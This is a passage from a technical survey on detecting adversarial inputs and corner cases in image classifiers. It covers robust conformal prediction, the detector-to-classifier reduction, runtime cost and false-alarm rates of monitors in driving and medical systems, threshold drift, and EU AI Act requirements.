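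It also assumes exact averages, but Gendler and colleagues estimated them from 256 noisy copies of each image on CIFAR-10 and 64 on ImageNet. According to Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, correcting for the sampling error makes the sets include every class. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) obtained smaller sets by changing the score, but methods of this kind still needed about 10,000 copies per image.

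Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduced the number of noisy copies needed to about 150 on CIFAR-10 by counting instead of averaging, since yes-or-no counts permit tighter error bounds. In their method, a class enters the set if its score passes a fixed level on at least, say, 60% of the copies. To allow for an attack of length 0.25 with $\sigma = 0.5$, they lower the requirement to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.6)-0.5)$, or about 40%, before correcting for sampling error.

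Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) showed in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* that a single noisy copy can be enough. They add noise once to each calibration picture and once to the new one, and calibrate for a higher coverage than they need. To keep 90% coverage after an attack of length $d$, they need a coverage of $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.9)+d/\sigma)$ without an attack. The table gives this coverage for $\sigma = 0.5$ and the average size of their prediction sets on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

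| L2 limit on the attack | Coverage to calibrate for | Average classes in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 92.0% | 2.7 |
| 0.12 | 93.6% | 2.9 |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 3.7 |
| 0.37 | 97.8% | 4.5 |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 5.3 |
| 0.75 | 99.7% | 10 |

In the last row, the sets contain every class because about 200 calibration pictures are too few to establish a coverage of 99.7%. On ImageNet, the average set had 14 of the 1,000 classes for attacks of up to 0.06 and 18 for attacks of up to 0.12. At the smaller limit, only 14% of the sets had a single class. Processing 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a large vision transformer behind a denoising network took 33 seconds with one copy of each picture and 71 minutes with 128.

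The saving makes the method less reliable. Coverage under attack holds on average over the random noise, so an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break it. The prediction sets also vary more from one run to the next.

Boundary Status and the size of a robust conformal set are both counts of classes. The robust set omits the true class at most 10% of the time, even under attack, while a sampled Boundary Status has no such limit. This guarantee covers only the true class, so the other classes in the set may not be reasonable guesses. It is also an average over all pictures, so coverage can be lower for difficult ones.

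A large set is also weak evidence of an attack, because ordinary pictures in the table already get an average of nearly four classes out of ten at a limit of 0.25. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that makes the set as large as possible so that the prediction becomes useless. Robust coverage does not protect against this, since a set of all ten classes always contains the true one.

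### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that any detector robust to attacks of size $e$ can be used to build a classifier robust to attacks of size $e/2$. Detection is therefore closer in difficulty to classification than one might expect, given that a detector only has to notice that something is wrong, not recover the right answer.

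Here a "detector" is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on a picture $x$ if it accepts $x$ with the correct label, and either rejects or correctly labels every input within $e$ of $x$. The new classifier handles an input $\hat x$ in two steps:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within $e/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.

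Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $e/2$ to reach $\hat x$. Any input within $e/2$ of $\hat x$ is then within $e$ of $x$, so if the detector accepts it, its label is correct. The search always finds an accepted input, because $x$ itself is within $e/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The new classifier therefore labels $\hat x$ correctly. Engineers use the same argument to show that an error-correcting code that can detect $e$ errors can correct $e/2$ of them.

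This classifier is impractical because its second step searches a space with thousands of dimensions for an input that a neural network accepts, and no efficient method is sure to find one. But the construction needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that data limits robust classifiers more than computing power does. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already make a network fully robust on its training pictures, but it is hard to extend that robustness to new ones. A very strong detector would therefore imply a breakthrough in robust classification, which its designers never claimed.

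Tramèr checked 14 published detectors in this way. He subtracted each detector's false-alarm rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100% to get a lower limit on the accuracy the results imply. For example, a detector by Raghuram and colleagues had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10, which leaves 56%. For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was more robust than the best one known at the time. The table shows five of the detectors.

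| Detector | Attack size $e$ | Implied accuracy at $e/2$ | Best known classifier at $e/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Feature squeezing, ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

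On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker can therefore often replace one digit with another, and no detector could detect the replacement.

Failing the check doesn't prove that a result is false. Tramèr allows that a detector may contain such a breakthrough, or that unlimited computation at prediction time may make robust classification easier than anyone has shown. Many of the 14 papers also tested only fixed attacks, and he reads their detection rates as claims about every attack of the same size. A claim to detect only FGSM and Carlini-Wagner inputs doesn't conflict with the theorem. Passing the check also proves little, since stronger attacks later completely defeated the log-odds test of Roth and colleagues, one of the two that passed.

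The reduction also works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust at $e/2$ becomes a detector that is robust at $e$ if it rejects every input with a differently labelled point within $e/2$. Certificates make this practical, because they can rule out such points without a search. The ResNet-50 above was correct and certified at a radius of 0.25 on 53.6% of ImageNet pictures, so rejecting every input without a certificate at 0.25 gives a detector that is robust at 0.5 on the same 53.6%. Without the option to reject, the figure at 0.5 is 47.6%, so rejection adds only six percentage points here.

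Results from detectors with proven guarantees are consistent with the theory. One certified CIFAR-10 classifier reached 39% at an L-infinity distance of 4/255, and a separately designed certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. Recent work has similar limits. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a detector whose formal guarantee holds only for a certified subset of inputs, within an L2 radius that the defender announces. The detector also refuses some clean inputs, which the paper presents as a deliberate trade-off.

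Tramèr's argument assumes a detector that judges one input at a time, so it doesn't apply directly to batch tests such as USAD. It also assumes a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjacent pixels changed, doesn't obey it. The argument also doesn't apply to unaltered corner cases, because there a detector doesn't have to withstand the worst input in a neighbourhood.

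## Use in safety-critical systems

A boundary score makes a system safer only if the system responds usefully when the score is high. A car could slow down, give more weight to another sensor, or hand control to the driver. A driver who hasn't been watching the road may need several seconds to take over, so the car has to stay safe by itself until then. A medical device usually has more time, so it can request another scan, or abstain and pass the case to a doctor. An inspection line can photograph a part again under different lighting or send it to a person, though either response slows production.

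*From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes between asking a clinician a brief question and handing over the whole case. A question is worthwhile if a small correction will probably settle the matter, but a handover is better if the case falls outside the conditions in which the system was validated. Uncertainty near the decision boundary gives little help with this choice, because it can be high for a badly lit image, an ambiguous one or an attacked one. Taking another picture may fix bad lighting, but it won't help when the attack is a sticker on a road sign.

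A monitor's output can also feed into a larger safety model. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), a classifier sorts German traffic signs into 43 classes, and a statistical test compares each picture with training pictures of the predicted class. A Bayesian network, which represents how uncertain events depend on each other, then uses the predicted speed limit and the test result to select the safest action. A boundary score could replace the statistical test.

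### The computing cost

At 30 frames a second and 10,000 samples per frame, zoNNscan has to run the classifier 300,000 times a second. If each run takes one millisecond and the runs happen in sequence, a single frame takes ten seconds. *EvoEye* (2026) puts the control cycle of a driving system at 50 to 100 milliseconds, which leaves time for at most 100 runs. A graphics processor can do many runs at once, but the car's other software also needs it. The hazard analysis in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) includes a perception system that responds too late for the car to brake or steer.

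Taking 100 samples per frame reduces the load to 3,000 classifier runs a second, but there is then a 37% chance that all 100 samples miss a competing class that fills 1% of the neighbourhood. Fewer samples may be enough if the changes to the input are well chosen. For detecting misclassified pixels in retinal images, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* reports an AUROC of 0.881 from six flipped or rotated copies, compared with 0.722 from 30 runs with dropout. The method using six copies was also 3.1 times as fast.

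Running a classifier on even six altered copies of an input may not be worth the extra computing time. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh applied six mild changes to each image, such as a small rotation and JPEG compression, and combined the share of unchanged labels with the change in confidence into a score. This took 8 to 15 times as long as a single run. On clean images, the score was worse on average than the top-class probability at detecting errors in every family of networks they tried.

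Even with early stopping, Wang and colleagues needed more than 860 copies to clear an ordinary image in one MNIST setting. At that rate, a camera would need about 26,000 runs a second. The number of runs also varies from frame to frame, so engineers have to reserve enough time for the slowest frame.

It is more promising to scan only the frames that a quick first check flags. If the check flags one frame in 100 and each scan takes 10,000 samples, the average falls to about 101 classifier runs per frame. Each scan still takes just as long, so the car has to act cautiously while it waits for the result. The scan also can't catch inputs that the first check misses. A check for low confidence, for example, will miss most images from attacks that make the classifier confident in the wrong class.

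Kalita and Singh offer a first stage with a guarantee. If a change $T$ alters the label of an input $x$, the logit margin $\gamma(x)$ can't have been larger than the following bound:

$$\gamma(x) \le \sqrt{2}\,\|z(T(x))-z(x)\|_2$$

The right-hand side measures how far the change moves the list of logits $z$. The check works in three steps:

1. Apply the six changes to a set of unlabelled calibration images, and record the largest value of the right-hand side for each image.
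2. Choose a threshold that about 95% of these values don't exceed.
3. For a new image, run the classifier once and skip the sampling if the logit margin is above the threshold.

If the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, there is at most a 5% chance that the check skips an image whose label one of the six changes would alter. The highest rate in 84 runs was 0.3%. On average the check skipped 23% of images, and the classifier was right about 98.9% of these, compared with 82.6% of the others. The share skipped ranged from 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for convolutional networks to 63.5% of images from STL-10, another photo collection, for transformers. The guarantee covers only the six changes, so an attack can still get past the check.

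Small devices may be unable to run a classifier repeatedly on each input. *SNAP-UQ* (2025), a monitor for microcontrollers, predicts each layer's activity from the layer before it and treats a large prediction error as a warning sign. *TCUQ* (2025) needs only one run per input because it compares the classifier's recent outputs and features over time. Successive video frames are slightly different pictures of the same scene, so counting label changes between them gives a rough label change rate without extra runs. But the frames are not random samples from the neighbourhood of an input, and an attack that persists across frames may keep the wrong label stable.

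Sampling is much more practical offline. Scoring 10,000 recorded images with 10,000 samples each takes 100 million runs, or less than three hours at 10,000 runs a second. Engineers can then inspect the highest-scoring images, add some of them to a test set, or label them for training. A false alarm takes a person only a few seconds to dismiss. Engineers should still compare the selection with one based on plain confidence, which may find the same images with one run per image.

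The approach also suits inputs with few dimensions. Scher and Trügler estimate how likely realistic errors, such as sensor noise, are to change a given prediction, using a separate error model for each application. One of their examples is predicting fog at an airport. They also suggest that an insurer could check every automated decision this way and have a person review those that such errors are likely to change. They consider their sampling method suitable only for inputs with few dimensions, which rules out ordinary camera images.

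### How many alarms are true

A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate produces 18 false alarms a minute on video from a camera running at 30 frames a second. Alarms are also harder to act on when real attacks are rare, because a larger share of them are false. Suppose one input in 10,000 is adversarial and the detector catches 99% of them. In a million inputs, it catches 99 of the 100 adversarial ones but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 standard ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are right. The table repeats the calculation for other false-alarm rates.

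| False-alarm rate | False alarms per minute | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 18 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1.8 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.18 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 0.018 | 91% |

Even the 0.2% false-alarm rate that Roth and colleagues reported for their best network would make only about 5% of the alarms right.

A car that brakes for no reason can cause a crash, so even one false alarm an hour might be too many. At 30 frames per second, that is one frame in 108,000. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false-alarm rate is below this, an engineer would need to test it on about 324,000 independent standard frames without a single false alarm. Frames from the same drive aren't independent, so the test would have to cover many drives.

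Dependence between frames also weakens the popular remedy of waiting for several flagged frames in a row. If frames were independent, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would falsely flag three in a row only about once in nine hours. But successive frames show almost the same scene, so whatever raises the score of one frame, such as glare, will probably raise the next two as well.

Testing frames in batches also produces false alarms. With batches of 50 frames and a 5% false-alarm rate per batch, USAD would give 1.8 false alarms a minute. Even this rate isn't guaranteed, because 50 successive frames from one street don't resemble a random draw from the reference set. Zhou and colleagues designed USAD for a provider that monitors incoming queries. It can rank the images in a flagged batch by how much each contributed to the alarm, but its guarantee doesn't cover this ranking.

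*EvoEye* reports results for a driving monitor at fixed false-alarm rates, which is rare and useful. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor detected 22% of the dangerous cases in which another car cut in on a highway, and 37% of its alarms were correct. At intersections, it detected 56% of the dangerous cases, and 80% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that about 3% of the highway cases and 7% of the intersection cases were dangerous. If only one in 10,000 intersection cases were dangerous, about 0.6% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

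Uncertainty alarms are more likely to be correct when they are used to detect ordinary classification errors rather than attacks, because ordinary errors are more common. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), networks that classified brain tumours in MRI scans were correct about 96.3% of the time. When they deferred the least certain 5% of scans to a radiologist, accuracy on the rest rose to 98.0%. In 1,000 scans, undetected errors would fall from 37 to 19. About 18 of the 50 deferred scans would therefore have been misclassified, so more than a third of the alarms would be correct, but about half of the errors would still go undetected.

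### Combining nine measures

In *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023) tested SPROUT, a monitor that withholds a classifier's suspicious outputs. They argue that the rest of a system can handle a missing answer more easily than a wrong one. SPROUT computes nine kinds of uncertainty measure, including the top-class probability, the entropy of the output, and disagreement with other classifiers. A random forest uses these values to determine whether to release the classifier's answer.

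They trained the random forest on results from 29 datasets and tested it on four others, with eight types of classifier. Most of the datasets were tables of numbers, such as records of network traffic. In the best example, a classifier with an error rate of 22.6% made no errors among the answers that SPROUT released, and SPROUT withheld almost no correct answers. SPROUT did much worse with a decision tree on another dataset. It halved the share of inputs that got a wrong answer, from about 14.8% to 7.4%, but withheld about one answer in eight, and 40% of the withheld answers were correct.

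One of the nine measures, neighbour agreement, resembles boundary uncertainty. It counts how many of the 19 data points nearest to an input the classifier assigns to the same class. It had the lowest importance in the random forest, at 0.004 out of a total of 1, and was among the slowest to compute. The measures based on agreement among several other classifiers had a combined importance of 0.87.

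This result is discouraging for boundary uncertainty, but not decisive. The neighbours were real data points, which can be much farther from the input than random samples in a small cube. A measure can also have a low importance score because it carries the same information as others in the forest. Zoppi and colleagues didn't test deep networks designed for images, where small changes to the input matter most.

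### Recent tests in driving and medicine

Driving systems have to find objects as well as classify them. *TRIM* (2026) points out that when a detector misses an object, there may be no candidate detection left, and therefore no confidence to check. A score computed for each detected object would then have nothing to measure, but sampling around the image could help if the detector found the object in some of the changed copies.

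*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports that FAME, a monitor that checks a driving network's behaviour against a specification, detected 29 of 31 failures that the driving system itself did not signal. FAME raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios, which puts the true rate of false alarms below 3.6% per scenario with 95% confidence. This limit is far too loose to show that the monitor would be tolerable in daily traffic.

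The driving test most similar to neighbourhood sampling is in *Lost in Fog* (2026), which added noise to the camera images of a model that explains its driving in words and raised an alarm if the explanation changed. With mild noise, the alarm caught 78.7% of the cases in which the planned path moved by more than five metres, with a false-alarm rate of 4.1%. With severe noise, it caught 63.3%, and the false-alarm rate rose to 27.1%. The test compared each noisy image with the clean original, which a car on the road doesn't have. A car could compare the image it receives with further altered copies, but if the image is already badly damaged, the model may make the same mistake on all the copies.

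*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) also reports a trade-off between speed and quality in monitors that check whether a driving model's stated reasoning matches its planned path. A monitor with fixed rules takes about two milliseconds per plan, but it flagged only 2 of 9 unsafe cases and raised false alarms in 20 of 91 safe ones. Monitors that use a language model as a judge caught more unsafe cases, but some were too slow to check every plan.

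Deferral has a longer history in medicine. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) traces it through two studies that used confidence thresholds. In a 2017 study of diabetic eye disease by Leibig and colleagues, referring the cases the model was least confident about to a doctor made the remaining decisions more accurate. The other study, by Dolezal and colleagues in 2022, used tissue images from several hospitals.

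The rule for deciding which pixels to defer can matter as much as the uncertainty score. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* multiplied the variation among the six copies by one minus the confidence, so the system deferred pixels that were both unstable and close to a tie. Deferring 12% of pixels cut the error rate among the rest by 55%. Setting a separate threshold for each image cut the error rate by about 80%, but deferred 25% of pixels. Doctors may find it impractical to review so many scattered pixels, and *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) warns that too much deferral makes a system less useful.

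A score that works well for detecting unfamiliar images isn't necessarily good for finding errors. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025), networks trained to identify the ultrasound scanner detected unusual fetal images better than networks trained to identify the view of the fetus. But the scanner networks' uncertainty scores were less useful for deciding when a view classifier should abstain.

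None of these results comes from routine use. According to its paper, the MRI deferral rule is only a candidate and still needs external validation. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes two monitors for automated vehicles but tests them only separately and qualitatively, leaving the automatic switch to a fallback system and tests on public roads for future work. There seems to be no public account of a vehicle, medical device or inspection line in regular service that samples neighbourhoods to detect adversarial inputs or corner cases. Manufacturers may use such monitors without disclosing it, but outsiders cannot then check how well they work.

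### Thresholds when the data change

A threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only while the distribution of scores for standard inputs stays the same. If these scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold is 0.53. If a dirty lens then raises every score by 0.1, the false-alarm rate rises to about 9%, or more than 160 false alarms a minute at 30 frames a second. If a new camera instead lowers every score by 0.1, false alarms almost disappear, but the detector misses more of the inputs it should catch.

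AUROC can stay high even when a monitor's detection rate at a fixed threshold falls sharply, because it depends only on the order of the scores. In *EvoEye*, a monitor called FusionMonitor had an AUROC of 0.965 on ordinary intersection cases and 0.960 on harder ones, but at the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, its detection rate fell from 54% to 6%. The scores probably shifted while staying in mostly the same order, so the old threshold no longer fitted.

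Kalita and Singh tested how well thresholds carry over from some kinds of image damage to others. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of normal inputs correctly cleared. Sampling around the image made the threshold less dependable in this test, with a balanced accuracy of 0.72 for the consistency score and 0.94 for the top-class probability.

A change in how common each class is can move the correct decision boundary as well as the scores. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) notes that decisions based on class probabilities shift when the balance of classes does. Suppose a network learns from scans of which 10% show a disease, and a clinic then uses it on scans of which only 1% do. If the network gives a scan a 50% probability of showing the disease, the actual chance is only about 8%. The scan lies on the network's decision boundary, but a doctor who knew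 the local figures wouldn't consider it borderline.

Wrong answers that stay stable under small changes to the input are more dangerous. Kalita and Singh trained networks on retinal scans in which only 8% showed drusen, a type of deposit under the retina, and tested them on scans in which a quarter did. One network recognised just 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers were as stable under small changes as its correct ones. Correcting for the new class balance raised the average recognition rate across their networks from 14% to 53%, without sampling around the images. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that abstention can harm patients with under-represented conditions even when a model's confidence looks accurate on average.

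*TCUQ* continuously updates the alarm threshold from recent uncertainty scores. This can keep the number of alarms manageable, but a gradual decline in image quality may go unnoticed because the threshold rises with the scores. An attacker might also raise the threshold deliberately by first sending many difficult inputs. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* instead recommends keeping the threshold fixed after validation on outside data. A new hospital may still differ from the validation sites, so someone has to keep checking the false-alarm rate on new images.

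### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to detect adversarial inputs. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, security measures must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks including adversarial examples. The article does not specify a method. Adversarial training, a second sensor or a detector could each help meet the requirement, but the law firm Lewis Silkin observes that the Act gives little indication of which measures are appropriate.

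A separate paragraph of the article covers accidental errors. It requires systems to be as resilient as possible and mentions backup and fail-safe plans. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unintended outputs. A boundary monitor that only finds corner cases could therefore help a system meet the resilience requirement, but it would be poor evidence that the system is protected against attacks.

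These rules don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the EU adopted in 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, postponed them and changed which products they cover:

| System | Does Article 15 apply directly? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as some biometric systems | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components of medical devices that need outside assessment | Yes, unless equivalent medical rules replace parts of it | 2 August 2028 |
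| AI safety components of machinery | No, but machinery law will get corresponding requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
| Road vehicles and civil aviation | No, but their own laws are to adopt corresponding requirements | No fixed date |

An inspection camera that only sorts parts by quality may fall outside the high-risk rules, but one that stops a machine to protect workers could count as a safety component. A system on the market before the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new rules unless its design changes significantly.

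Manufacturers still lack detailed technical standards for compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online guide updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard, which covers quality management. Standards for the other requirements were still in development.

For road vehicles, the main international documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, such as when a camera fails to recognise an unusual object. It is relevant to corner cases but excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends this kind of safety work to AI components and errors in their outputs. A monitor could help a manufacturer follow either document, but neither prescribes sampling around an input.

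Medical and aviation guidance also leaves the choice of method open. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices includes adversarial inputs among the security threats to consider. According to *OmniMed-Jev*, regulators and professional bodies also expect developers to describe a medical system's uncertainty and when it defers to a person. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning calls for monitoring whether inputs stay within the conditions a system was designed for. A boundary score can't do this alone, because an input outside those conditions may lie far from every boundary.
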